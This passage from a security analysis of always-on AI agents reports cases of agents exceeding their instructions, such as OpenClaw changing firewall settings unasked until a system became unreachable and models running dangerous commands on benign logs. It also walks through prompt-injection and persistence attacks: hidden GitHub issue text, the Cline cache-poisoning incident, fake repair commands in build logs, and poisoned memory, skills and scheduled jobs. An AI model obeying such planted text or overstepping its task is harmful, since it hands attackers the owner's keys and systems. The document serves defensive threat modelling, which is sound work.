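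At the average rate, an agent that reads 200 new issues a day will meet a hostile one about once in 45 years. But few projects are attacked at the average rate. The gemini-cli project received four attacks between March 7 and August 19, 2026, and Microsoft's agent-framework received three within ten days in July. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, and gemini-cli's numbers rose by about 7,300 between its first attack and its last. Roughly one item in 2,000 was therefore an attack, more than a thousand times the average rate. At that rate, an agent reading 200 issues a day would meet a hostile one every ten days.

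Attacks also appear in little-known repositories. Twelve of the 25 attacked repositories that still exist had fewer than ten stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Most of these were personal projects whose owners use coding agents, or belonged to one account that filed the same bait issue in 11 of its own repositories in one day. The issue asked any agent that worked on it to follow the account and star its projects. Attacks arrive in clusters, and those 11 issues, all one person's idea, make up a quarter of the attacks in the census.

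The true number of attacks is certainly higher than 43, because Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text and left out instructions in plain sight, in commit messages and in code. Their archive also held only a small sample of comments, and their screening models may have missed some attacks. But some of the 43 look like the work of security researchers, since six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Nakibly and Babo counted these because such services can receive real secrets too.

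A hostile issue also stays dangerous after it is filed. When Nakibly and Babo checked again on November 10, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. The account that filed the bait had removed seven of its issues, and only one attacked project had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue does not delete its text. An always-on agent that searches old issues for duplicates can meet an attack months after it was posted.

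To see whether the attacks could work, the authors replayed all 43 offline against five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The tools were dummies that recorded each request without carrying it out. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, complied in eight cases, or 19%, and in none once the authors removed the hidden text. Seven of those eight attacks targeted triage agents. Luna followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge the agent's verdict, such as a label or an approval, but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets.

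Each model gave one response per attack, so the replay tested only the first step of multi-step attacks, and the real projects may have better or worse defences than the replay did. The result still matters for always-on agents because reading 1,200 items a day costs money, and an owner who wants to keep the bill down will be tempted to use a small model, which may well be the easiest to fool.

The stronger models had a different problem. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, and Sonnet in 16. In those runs, both the attack and the legitimate task failed. A user who was present would notice the missing answer, but a triage agent that stops answering overnight may go unnoticed, and stopping it may be all the attacker wanted.

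*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 injections, roughly 13 per million. That is close to the 16 per million for all AI-directed hidden text on GitHub. It should not be compared with the one in 3.3 million for attacks, because many of these injections came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems away from their content or to identify bots.

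In April 2026 Google published a study of Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Google searched the archive for known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. Google gives no rate per page, but it reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and it expects attacks to become more common and more skilful. The archive leaves out most social media, which agents also read.

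Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) covers Google's study alongside one by the security firm Forcepoint. Forcepoint's researchers found a page with complete instructions for an AI agent to make a PayPal payment. They also found the same injection templates on several domains, and took this as a sign of organised tools. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools aimed at AI agents.

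Injections are much more common in CVs. In a study of 196,682 CVs from May 2026, roughly 1% contained hidden injections, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. A recruiter's agent that reads 200 CVs a day would encounter about two injections daily, compared with one every 45 years for the GitHub agent at the average rate. Job applicants have an obvious reason to hide injections in their CVs and can do it for free. A designer without a measured rate for a channel can start by asking who would gain from fooling the agent there, and how easily they could do it.

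### Rare attacks and patient attackers

People who think the danger is overstated can support their view with a calculation. Suppose an agent reads 1,200 different items every day for a year, one in 3.3 million items is hostile, and 0.2% of attacks succeed. The chance of at least one successful attack is about one in 3,800. With Luna's 19% success rate, it is about one in 40. A user who makes 60 reads a day with the same weak model has a chance of about one in 800. Always-on reading therefore multiplies the risk by about 20, in line with the number of reads, but the starting risk is small.

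The calculation no longer holds once someone targets the agent. If each message has a 0.2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends one a day has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. Repeating the same text would work less well, and an attacker who learned from each failure could do much better.

The average rate works well for an agent that nobody has a particular reason to target, provided the owner revises it as attacks become more common. The case for patient attackers applies to any agent that holds something worth stealing or whose verdicts are worth forging, and the census suggests that such agents already attract most of the attacks. The developer's library from the inventory could belong to either group. At ten new issues a day, the average rate gives one attack in about 900 years. But if thousands of other projects install the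 library, the developer's right to push code is valuable, and that estimate is of little use.

Each row of the inventory needs two more entries: the number of new outside items per day, and whether anyone has a reason to target the agent through that source. The first is easy to count, but the developer will have to use a week of their own data because public figures don't cover a private mailbox or a build log.

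The owner can also reduce the exposure. If the agent keeps a record of the messages it has read, the inbox check in the earlier example drops from 1,200 reads a day to 100, and an attack that fails the first time is not read again. Limiting how many runs one sender can cause in a day would spread those 250 rounds of practice over months again, at least for an attacker with a single account. A ban on new accounts would help less than one might expect. Of the 35 attacks in the census whose accounts still exist, only two came from accounts less than a month old, and the median account was 2.8 years old.

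## Trace how watched text becomes an action

Hostile text does no harm until the agent acts on it. Ordinary software carries out most of the steps between the text's arrival and its effect. A designer can trace these steps for each row of the inventory and ask what a user would have done at each one if a request-response assistant had received the same text.

| Stage | What happens | What the user of a request-response assistant could do |
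|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A timer, an event or a new line starts a run | Choose when to ask, and have a reason for asking |
| Context assembly | Software gathers the standing instruction, the event, and any files or messages that go with it | Pick the item to read, often after looking at it |
| Reading | The model takes the event to be a bug report, a failure, a request or something else | Notice a misreading in the conversation and correct it |
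| Tool choice | The model picks a tool and fills in the details | Refuse the step, if the product asks first |
| Execution | Software carries out the call with the owner's accounts and keys | Very little, since the call already has the user's authority |
| Visible result | A label, comment, file change or alert appears, or nothing does | Read the answer and compare it with the question |

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's work into five stages: initialization, input, inference, decision and execution. This list starts earlier than the table, with the loading of plugins and settings. It has no stage for what wakes the agent or for what the owner sees afterwards, the two points where the user's absence matters most.

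Harm can also come before the model has read a file's contents. In *Step-Zero Attack*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents only the path to a compressed archive that understated how much data it held. In 32 of 42 combinations of model and surrounding software, the agent unpacked more than 4 MiB, the safe limit the researchers had set but not told it about. In 26 of them, this happened before the model had seen any of the contents. A user would have been little help, because unpacking was a sensible way to look inside and a listing of the archive showed nothing odd. An always-on agent that opens every attachment takes the same risk more often, with nobody there to notice if the disk fills up.

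### One issue, two texts

On July 29, 2026, someone opened issue 28575 in gemini-cli, the repository of Google's command-line coding agent. Nakibly and Babo use this issue to introduce their census. On GitHub's website, it is an ordinary bug report about a crash when an access key contains special characters.

GitHub stores an issue as Markdown, plain text with simple marks for headings, links and so on, and converts it into the rendered page that people see. HTML comments don't appear on that page. The maintainer reads the rendered page, but most agents receive the raw Markdown, including any comments. An HTML comment in issue 28575 contained instructions for the project's own agent.

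Opening the issue would normally be enough to start the triage agent. A maintainer could later have asked an assistant whether the bug was a duplicate, and the assistant would have received the same hidden text. The only difference at this stage is that the maintainer might have read the visible report and never asked.

The comment addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by its role and claimed that the agent was in a special maintenance mode with a single task. It named the shell tool that the agent really had. If the agent had complied, it would have copied the workflow's GitHub token, a key that lets the workflow act on the repository, to where later steps could read it. The comment also told the agent to encode the token, which would have defeated GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs, and to store it under a field name that resembled the agent's normal output and would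 have looked familiar to a maintainer glancing at the result.

There is no record of harm from this issue. Nakibly and Babo counted what people had posted and did not have access to the project's runs. In their offline replay, none of the five models obeyed this issue, but all five came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the replay is weak evidence about how an agent built on one of Google's models would behave. The project's defences may have stopped the attack, or the agent may have ignored it. The same repository received another hidden attack that day, issue 28574, which tried to forge the triage agent's verdict.

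Attackers usually put the hidden text below a plausible visible report, often a short bug description or a typo fix. Hidden text is so common on GitHub that its presence alone does not indicate an attack. Nakibly and Babo found it in 5.1% of the README files (a project's introductory page) of the two million most popular repositories, and only four of those repositories contained an attack.

Whether text is hidden also depends on where a person reads it. GitHub strips out styling that hides text, but package registries and documentation sites that display the same README keep that styling. A maintainer who checks the file on one of those sites can miss text that GitHub would show, while an agent receives the text in either case.

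Software can remove hidden comments before the agent reads an issue, but some projects use such comments to coordinate their own agents. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers recording an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment on those projects can type an identical marker. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a real marker, and did not check whether the software reading the markers verifies who wrote them. They recommend filtering hidden text by author, so that a project keeps its own comments and drops those from outsiders.

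### The release that Cline did not make

The attackers in a case that did reach users probably got in through a similar triage agent at Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant. Security researcher Adnan Khan described the weakness in *Clinejection* (2026), and Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the company's account.

On December 21, 2025, Cline added a workflow that started Anthropic's Claude whenever anyone opened an issue. Claude could run shell commands, and the workflow pasted the issue's title into its prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like a tool error and asked Claude to install a helper package before continuing the triage. Claude installed the package in every test on a copy of the repository. Installing a package can run code that its author wrote, so the attacker's code ran before Claude could inspect it. Continuing the triage would have left the maintainers with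 a normal-looking reply.

The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not publish anything. However, GitHub lets workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, a store of downloaded components that speeds up later runs. Code running in the triage job could push the genuine entries out of the cache and put altered ones in their place. Cline's release job ran every night at about 2 a.m. UTC, loaded components from that cache, and had the keys for publishing new versions. Someone who traced only the triage agent's own tools would have missed this route.

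Khan reported the problem on January 1, 2026 and got no substantive answer. He published on February 9, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But Cline deleted the wrong key for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one working. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used that key to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer.

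Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. By then, developers had downloaded the altered one roughly 4,000 times, according to the security firm StepSecurity, cited in The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security firm, judged the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the script did not start its background service. Whoever held the key could have sent the same developers much more harmful code.

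The evidence that the triage agent was the entry point is strong but circumstantial. Rizwan presents the workflow as the cause, but he describes what an attacker could have done with it and does not identify a hostile issue. Khan found that the nightly release job failed in odd ways between January 31 and February 3, and that the failures matched the traces left by his own publicly available cache-poisoning tool. He says it is unclear whether the attacker came in through the triage workflow, but he considers that "the most obvious path". On February 10 an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold working publishing keys for Cline.

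A maintainer who asked Claude to sort the day's issues would have seen their titles, and Khan's was strange enough to stand out. With the workflow, the code could run without anyone looking at the title. Rizwan concludes that a model with a shell and untrusted input is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline now says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

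### How many workflows are open to hijacking

The *Comment and Control* study examined how common such openings are. Fendley and colleagues built a tool that attacks a workflow in much the same stages as the trace. It first analyses the workflow's code to find which events lead to the agent and what they must contain, for instance a comment that starts with a certain word. It then runs the workflow with the tool's markers in place, notes what warnings surround them in the prompt, and makes test calls to the agent's tools to learn which ones work. A language model uses this information to write an attack, which the tool tries and then revises based on how far it got.

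The researchers collected GitHub workflows from repositories with at least one change in the past year, and every public template on n8n. The tool hijacked 4,174 of the 112,568 GitHub workflows (3.7%) and eight of the 9,154 n8n templates. The researchers included workflows whether or not they used AI, so the rate among those that contain an agent is presumably higher. The hijackable GitHub workflows relied on 15 widely used components, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI, and many of these workflows probably share the same few weaknesses. People copy n8n templates to build their own workflows, so copies of the eight could be running in any number of systems.

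Six of the nine GitHub cases that the researchers describe individually had a warning in the prompt that the outside text was untrusted, and three of those six also limited which commands the agent could run. Google's own component for running Gemini CLI had both defences. The tool attacked it with a bug report whose instructions looked like routine diagnostics. The attack used only permitted commands, one of which could read a credential from a place that the restrictions did not cover. Google has fixed the flaw.

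The researchers tested what made the attacks work on nine pairings of component and model, with up to ten attempts in each of three trials. The complete tool got past the defences in all nine, after six attempts or fewer on average. Without what it had learned about the trigger, it succeeded in one. Two general methods for making models break their rules succeeded only against a component that placed no limits on commands. An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing what triggers a particular agent and what it can do, which anyone can read in the workflow files of a public repository. Profiling one workflow cost about $0.62 in model use and took eight minutes, and 90% of the attacks that followed finished within an hour.

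Triggers are a useful place to defend for the same reason. Fendley and colleagues recommend that an agent with powerful access start only when an authorised person triggers it or a maintainer approves. Their own attacks with hidden text and late edits show that this protection is limited.

### A repair instruction in the build log

The developer's agent from the inventory has a standing order to keep the build passing. Suppose a stranger opens a pull request containing a test that fails. The test prints a message that attributes the failure to a damaged library and includes a command to fetch a replacement. The message also has a reference number, as if it came from the team's own repair manual.

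1. The watching script passes on every line that contains the word "error", so the stranger's line wakes the agent. A developer would have run the build to test a change of their own.
2. The line reaches the model alone, in a session that may already be full of earlier repairs. On GitHub a person would see whose pull request had produced it.
3. The model has to decide whether the line describes a failure or directs a repair. A developer might ask a colleague whether the manual exists.
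4. The model chooses the shell, the same tool it uses for every real repair. An assistant in its default mode would often ask for permission here.
5. The command runs on the developer's computer, with their GitHub account and mailbox within reach.
6. The build passes, or the agent reports that it replaced a library. Both look like a job well done.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested the third step on security logs, using GPT-4o-mini. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions had no effect. Summaries were much easier to corrupt than classifications or recommended repairs, which matters when the owner sees only the agent's summary of the log.

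Shah found that text that looks official works better than a blunt command. GPT-4o did not follow a log entry announcing a system override in any of five trials, but followed one citing an invented procedure number in all five. Mistral's Devstral 2 ran an attacker's command, and its stated reason was that the log documented the resolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro once flagged a command as suspicious, removed the address it would have sent data to, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

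At the fourth step the command may look harmless. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-hunting programme. A repository contained normal setup instructions and a package built to fail on first use. The package's error message gave a command to initialise it, and that command fetched code from the attacker's server and ran it. A review of the repository's files would have found no malicious code. The agent hit the error, ran the command, and gave the attacker control of the computer with the developer's privileges. 0DIN recommends that agents show the user what a command will run, but an agent working overnight has no user present to see it.

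### No request to compare against

Many defences check whether an action serves what the user asked for. Qin and colleagues include checks of the agent's tool calls against the user's intent among the established protections against injection, and Deng and colleagues put such checks at the decision stage of their lifecycle. The retrained agents in the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH experiment worked the same way. All of these defences need a reference request, a statement of what the user wants that is specific enough to rule some actions out.

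A standing order has to be broad because it is written before the events it will apply to. The table compares how a check might evaluate the same actions after the hostile line appears in the log.

| Proposed action | User asks: "Why did last night's build fail?" | Standing order: "Keep the build passing" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the failing test | Fits | Fits |
| Install a package | Does not fit | Fits |
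| Change the version of a dependency | Does not fit | Fits |
| Skip the failing test | Does not fit | Arguably fits |
| Run the repair command from the log | Does not fit | Appears to fit |
| Email a project file to a stranger | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The check still catches crude theft, as the last row shows, but it is much weaker against an attacker who wants something close to the agent's normal work. Nakibly and Babo's replay offers a little support for this, since the only model that obeyed any attacks forged verdicts more readily than it leaked secrets. Adding labels is a triage agent's job, so a forged label looks like ordinary work, while printing a secret does not. With only 27 attacks to compare, the difference could easily be chance.

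A user who is present can give an equally vague instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* covers an attack on developers who use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. The code that lets an application submit reports is public by design, so an outsider can submit a fake report containing a repair instruction. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix unresolved Sentry issues, the agent fetches the fake report and may run the instruction. Researchers at the security company Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. "Fix unresolved Sentry issues" is nearly as broad as "keep the build passing", so it gives the check almost as little information. But the developer can at least watch the agent and make a narrower request next time, while the standing order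 applies to every event until someone rewrites it.

Building a narrower request from the event, such as "repair the missing library reported in this build", does not solve the problem when an attacker wrote part of the event. Here the attacker's line was written to claim that a library is missing, so the derived request would be to replace it, and the attacker's command would fit that request.

Broad orders can cause trouble even without an attacker. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check. The agent changed the firewall and restarted services without being asked, until the system became unreachable. Each step had some justification on its own, and the user had never said where to stop.

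The owner can recover part of the reference request by giving the agent narrower instructions. Shah tested three versions of an agent's instructions on log entries designed to make it run an attacker's code. GPT-4o ran the code in 22 of 30 trials when its instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems, in 28 when they required it to carry out fixes directly, and in none when they limited it to reporting. Four other models also complied more often when told to carry out fixes, Llama complied less often, and the two Claude models never ran the code. On logs with no attack in them, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a dangerous command in nine of 50 trials, but in none when told only to report.

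An agent that only reports problems leaves the developer with a broken build in the morning. The developer could list the repairs the agent may make, such as rerunning a failed test once or restoring a dependency to the version recorded in the project's files, and have it report everything else. A check can then compare each action with the list. An attacker can still try to trigger a permitted repair, and rerunning a test written by a stranger runs the stranger's code again.

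## Find what can be planted now and take effect later

Even if the developer's agent makes only the repairs on its list and every one succeeds, it may also save a note, for example that a certain download site is the right source for a missing library. That claim could have come from a stranger's error message. The next week, the agent may act on the note in a run that contains no new outside text.

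The threat model therefore needs a list of everything the agent can write that it or another program will later read or run. This list supplements the inventory of watched sources, which covers what comes in. For each entry, the designer asks what reads or runs it, when, with whose authority, and whether anything records where the content came from.

### Where planted text can wait

Maloyan and Namiot use the term "sleeper channel" for an injection that takes effect some time after it enters, with no action by the attacker in between. They distinguish five places where the planted item can sit.

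| Where it sits | Example | What makes it take effect | Does a request-response assistant have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | A forum post from an overnight run that is still in view | The next message in the same session | Yes, until the conversation ends |
| Long-term memory | A note that summarises an email | A related question in a later session | If the product has a memory |
| Skill (a saved procedure) | A routine the agent wrote at the suggestion of someone in a group chat | A task that calls for the routine | If it can write its own skills |
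| File | A new line in a settings file | Another program reads the file | If it can edit files |
| Scheduled job | A daily report to an outside address | The clock | If it can create scheduled jobs |

A planted file has no effect until a program reads it, but a scheduler starts its job at the set time even if the agent isn't running. Memory also includes notes that no one asked for, such as the summaries Chronicle made of its user's screen.

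Maloyan and Namiot sketch an attack in which the owner asks the agent to follow a web guide to configuring the command line. The guide includes a line for the shell's startup file. Once the agent adds it, the line runs whenever the owner opens a terminal, and no later check on the agent's behaviour would catch it. In another sketch, a member of a group chat gets the agent to write a skill that the owner's private sessions then load. This works only if the owner has given group sessions write access to the main workspace, which OpenClaw does not grant by default. Maloyan and Namiot mark some steps in both sketches as unconfirmed.

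### How far the effect lands from the intake

The second part of their classification describes how different the circumstances are when the planted item takes effect. They consider four differences.

- **Session:** the effect comes in a later stretch of context, whose transcript may not contain the attacker's text.
- **Channel:** the text arrived by email, say, and the effect comes in a chat or on the web.
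- **Person:** the effect reaches somebody else, such as one of the owner's contacts, who sees a message from the owner.
- **Program:** something other than the agent carries out the effect, such as the scheduler or the owner's terminal.

An attack can combine several of these, and each one leaves less evidence where an investigator would naturally look. If an agent leaks a file in the same session in which it read a hostile email, the transcript shows both the email and the leak. If the email became a note in March and a scheduled job in April, and the job sent its first report in May, the investigator needs the mail log, the memory files and the scheduler's history, as well as a reason to connect them.

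Maloyan and Namiot combine the five places with five degrees of separation to make a grid of 25 cells. Five cells are impossible. For example, text that exists only in one session's context cannot appear in the next. They credit earlier research with two cells, the ordinary injection that works at once and the poisoned memory that surfaces in a later session on the same channel. They sketch attacks for four more and leave the other 14 out of scope. The grid is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a survey of known attacks. A designer can ask which of the four differences could apply to each item the agent writes.

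### A health check that reports to a stranger

Their most detailed attack uses a scheduled job. They checked the relevant code paths in the late April 2026 version of OpenClaw, with the scheduler and outgoing network access turned on.

1. An attacker emails the owner a harmless-sounding tip about a daily health check. The tip includes a web address for the results, which the attacker controls.
2. The agent's memory system summarises the email in a note and keeps the address.
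3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email.
4. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that uses the address in it.
5. The scheduler runs the job every day and reports to the attacker.

OpenClaw accepts scheduling requests only from the owner, and the owner did make this one. The owner can see that the agent used the scheduling tool, but not that the address inside the job came from a stranger. OpenClaw's approval system would not help either, because it covers shell commands and doesn't check where the data in them came from. This is another case of the confused deputy, since the note combines the owner's authority with the attacker's target and doesn't record the source of either.

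OpenClaw puts markers around outside text and adds a warning not to trust it. Maloyan and Namiot tested this defense by giving a model the warning, the stored note inside its markers, and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 trials the model produced a valid job that reported to the attacker's address, and in the other it produced an empty result. In a two-stage version, it produced the attacker's job in seven of ten trials. They withheld the model's name for peer review, describing it only as a "frontier-class reasoning model".

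Seven successes in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a third to nine tenths. There was also no comparison without the warning, so the probe cannot show whether the warning helped. The model was doing what the owner had asked, since the owner wanted the check from the email and the email gave only one address. A more careful model could ask whether the owner recognises the address, but a model that is only better at resisting hostile instructions might still create the job, because the note need not contain any.

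Maloyan and Namiot preregistered a larger study, publishing its design before collecting data. The design requires at least 200 runs per condition, 50 ordinary turns between the intake and the effect, and attackers who adapt to the defence. It also compares the in-context warning with the gate they propose, which runs outside the model and checks a job's origins.

### What background reading leaves in memory

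The attack in the health-check example works only if the memory system saves the email and the owner asks about it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) measured how often such a chain completes when an agent picks up false claims during heartbeat, OpenClaw's periodic background run.

In the January 2026 version tested, heartbeat ran in the owner's session without appearing in the chat window. This makes sense for a product meant to follow up on earlier conversations and interrupt only when something matters, but the session could contain claims from a background run that the owner had never seen, alongside the owner's own words.

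The experiment ran on a closed copy of Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents post, so that no real agent would read the false posts. Zhang and colleagues wrote nine scenarios. Three recommended a version of a real software package with a security flaw that the next version fixed. Three promoted one of two invented cryptocurrency services without mentioning its weakness. Three praised academic papers that don't exist, with authors, conference and document number. None of the posts told the agent to do anything.

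Five agents with the same model and tools read the posts. Each had a different personality file, which made it bold, cheerful, curious, wise or skeptical. The researchers then asked an ordinary work question, such as which version of the package a team should install. They counted an agent as misled if it recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or cited the invented paper. A model judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

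In the first study, the question came straight after the background run, in the same session. The posts worked best when a moderator seemed to have written them and every comment agreed. The earlier figures of 61% for the bold agent and 17% for the skeptical one come from those conditions, as do 58% for the cheerful agent and 50% for the curious and wise ones. Agreement mattered more than the moderator's status. One doubtful comment sharply reduced the effect even when a moderator had posted the claim, while an ordinary user's post with unanimous support remained persuasive. That favours attackers, who can open several accounts more easily than they can become a moderator.

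Letting the agents search the web made little difference at this stage, and the bold agent's overall rate stayed at 61%. The agents could choose whether to search, and some that searched still believed the post.

In the second study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the claims could outlast the session. After the background run, the agent did some unrelated tasks. The owner then asked it, with varying firmness, to save what it had learned. The researchers closed the session, opened a new one, and asked the work question without mentioning the forum. A third study repeated this with a more realistic feed, in which the false post was one of 20 and harmless posts kept arriving. OpenClaw's software also removed old tool results from the session, as it normally does. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent saved the false claim and the share in which the claim misled it in the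 new session. Figures in brackets are for agents that could search the web.

| What the owner asked | One post: saved | One post: misled | Feed of 20: saved | Feed of 20: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% (0%) | 0% | 0% (0%) |
| Jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% (11%) | 9% | 4% (4%) |
| Save what you learned today | 40% | 24% (11%) | 18% | 11% (4%) |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% (22%) | 13% | 7% (4%) |
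| Review the whole session and save useful findings to the memory file | 91% | 76% (42%) | 29% | 18% (11%) |

The first row is a control. Without a request to save, the agents saved none of the claims, and none of them chose the bad option in the new session, so the errors in the other rows came from the saved notes. In these tests, the claims reached long-term memory only when the owner asked for a save, although the owner did not know what the agent would include.

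Even if the owner never asks, OpenClaw's software can prompt the agent to save important facts before compressing a long conversation to make room. A short test session may never trigger this prompt, but an agent that reads in the background all day can fill its session without the owner writing anything.

A false claim saved in memory usually had an effect. In the single-post tests without web search, there were 61% to 83% as many misled runs as runs that had saved the claim. Search helped more here than in the first study. In the finance scenarios, it cut the misled rate from 73% to 20% after the firmest request, perhaps because an unsupported note is easier to doubt than a discussion still in view. In the software scenarios, the rate fell only from 80% to 60%.

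The mixed feed is closer to what an agent would ordinarily see, so its much lower rates are a better guide to the risk from one false post. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs for each request, one for every pairing of scenario and personality, so small differences mean little. With the feed, for instance, agents saved less when told to save everything important than when asked to save what they had learned, but the gap is only two runs. The posts also stayed the same throughout, whereas a real attacker could post the claim many times or reword it for a particular agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, so these tests don't show how agents on a stronger model would do.

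### How OpenClaw treats memory now

In February 2026, MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, reported that OpenClaw stored web pages, the owner's commands and output from third-party skills identically, with no trust levels or expiry dates. A note from a stranger's page therefore had the same standing as one the owner had dictated. This loss of provenance allowed both the health-check attack and the false forum posts to work. Psychologists recognise a similar problem in people, who can remember a claim but forget that it came from an unreliable source.

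OpenClaw has since changed a good deal. On February 16, a contributor proposed removing heartbeat runs from the session's transcript when they ended in the all-clear reply, and a later version adopted this. Zhang and colleagues welcomed the change but argued that it did not solve the problem, because a background run could still process outside text in the session the owner uses.

According to OpenClaw, heartbeat still runs in the main session by default, but the owner can turn on a setting that gives each run a fresh one. That setting also saves money by cutting a run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. When a run finds something meaningful but doesn't notify the owner, the software keeps a short record and adds it to the model's context at the owner's next message, so a result the owner never saw shapes the answer.

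The handling of long-term memory has changed more. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, every entry in the memory index now has one of four origins: the owner, the agent working from the owner's content, untrusted outside content, or the system's own instructions. Ordinary code sets these labels in a database, and the model cannot change them by writing that a note came from the owner. A nightly process moves useful notes into the long-term memory file, but it excludes notes with an untrusted or system origin, however often the agent has looked them up. It also excludes everything written by heartbeat sessions, scheduled jobs and sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts). The agent can still find untrusted notes by searching, but they come with a warning.

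These rules would stop the simplest version of the attack, in which a background run saves a stranger's claim and a later session loads it automatically, but some other routes remain.

- **The mark on a conversation is temporary.** After the agent fetches a web page, the software treats the rest of that turn as untrusted, but the mark clears when the owner sends another message. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the request to save came in a new message. A note written then could draw on a page that the agent read several turns earlier.
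- **Only some tools set the mark.** Reading a local file does not, according to OpenClaw. If the agent downloads a document today and reads it tomorrow, the text can count as the agent's own work.
- **Recent notes may load by themselves.** OpenClaw gives two accounts of this. According to its architecture page, daily notes never enter the prompt automatically. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, today's and yesterday's notes load when the owner starts a new session with a plain reset command. Owners can settle the matter for their own version by putting a nonsense word in a daily note, resetting, and checking the session's context for it.
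- **The heartbeat checklist is separate from memory.** During a heartbeat the agent can replace its own checklist, and the next run receives the new text. A fresh session for each run therefore clears the conversation but not the checklist.

The labels can also keep trusted information out of long-term memory. When the software saves notes before compressing a conversation, it gives the whole file the label of its least trusted part, so a stranger's text can block the owner's facts in the same file. OpenClaw allows this so that a stranger's text is not treated as trusted because of the text beside it. An attacker might exploit this rule to make the agent forget things.

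### Changing the agent's standing orders

The most direct way to influence later runs is to change the instructions that start them. Two security companies demonstrated this on OpenClaw in early February 2026. In *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues (2026) at HiddenLayer set up a web page with hidden instructions and asked the agent to summarise it. The agent downloaded and ran a script without asking for approval, and the script added lines to the file that held the heartbeat checklist. Every 30 minutes after that, the agent contacted the researchers' server and carried out whatever tasks it found there.

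In Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, a document led the agent to add a new chat channel to its own settings, which gave an outsider the same access as the owner. The researchers used that access to schedule a task on the computer that rewrote the agent's personality file every two minutes, so removing the chat channel would not have ended their control. Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw or Open Door?* on February 4 that there was no sign of anyone using the technique in real attacks.

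OpenClaw now marks text from web pages and email as untrusted. Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* describes a way around this. The researchers wrote a harmless skill whose setup instructions asked the owner to add one line to the heartbeat file. The line told the agent to run the skill's routine at each heartbeat. As part of that routine, the agent checked for updates and applied the steps in the skill's change log. The researchers later published an update with a hostile step in the log. The agent read the step from a local file, which had no warning attached, and followed it.

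OpenClaw did not accept this as a vulnerability. Its maintainers regard the files in the agent's workspace as trusted, and hold that an owner who points the heartbeat file at somebody else's routine has chosen to trust that person. Terra Security replies that the owner approved the text as it stood at installation and had no say over the later version. Both positions fit the facts, but they differ over who should prevent the harm. The disagreement adds a question to the threat model: can anyone change this item after the owner has approved it?

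Software updates can also plant commands that the model never reads. Many agent programs support lifecycle hooks, commands that the program runs at set moments, such as when a session starts or a file is edited. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, published harmless plugins in a test marketplace, then issued updates that added malicious hooks. In a demonstration on Claude Code, the update loaded three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval.

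Of 1,000 runs on seven agent programs, 77% produced the full intended effect. The model blocked none of them, because the software runs hooks without calling it first. Microsoft Defender detected none of the hostile plugins, and three other scanners together missed 47.5%. These figures assume that the user has already installed the plugin and received the update, so they don't measure how easily an attacker could get that far. A hook that runs at the start of a session also affects a request-response coding assistant, but an always-on agent that opens a new session every half hour would run it 48 times a day, including at night.

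### Ordinary chatbots have memory too

Arguably, little of this depends on an agent being always on. A chat assistant with a memory can read a poisoned page because its user asked about it, save a false claim, and repeat it a month later without mentioning the source. Maloyan and Namiot count that attack as already known. The attacks by HiddenLayer and Zenity both began while the agent was doing a task for its user, and hooks do not need a background run.

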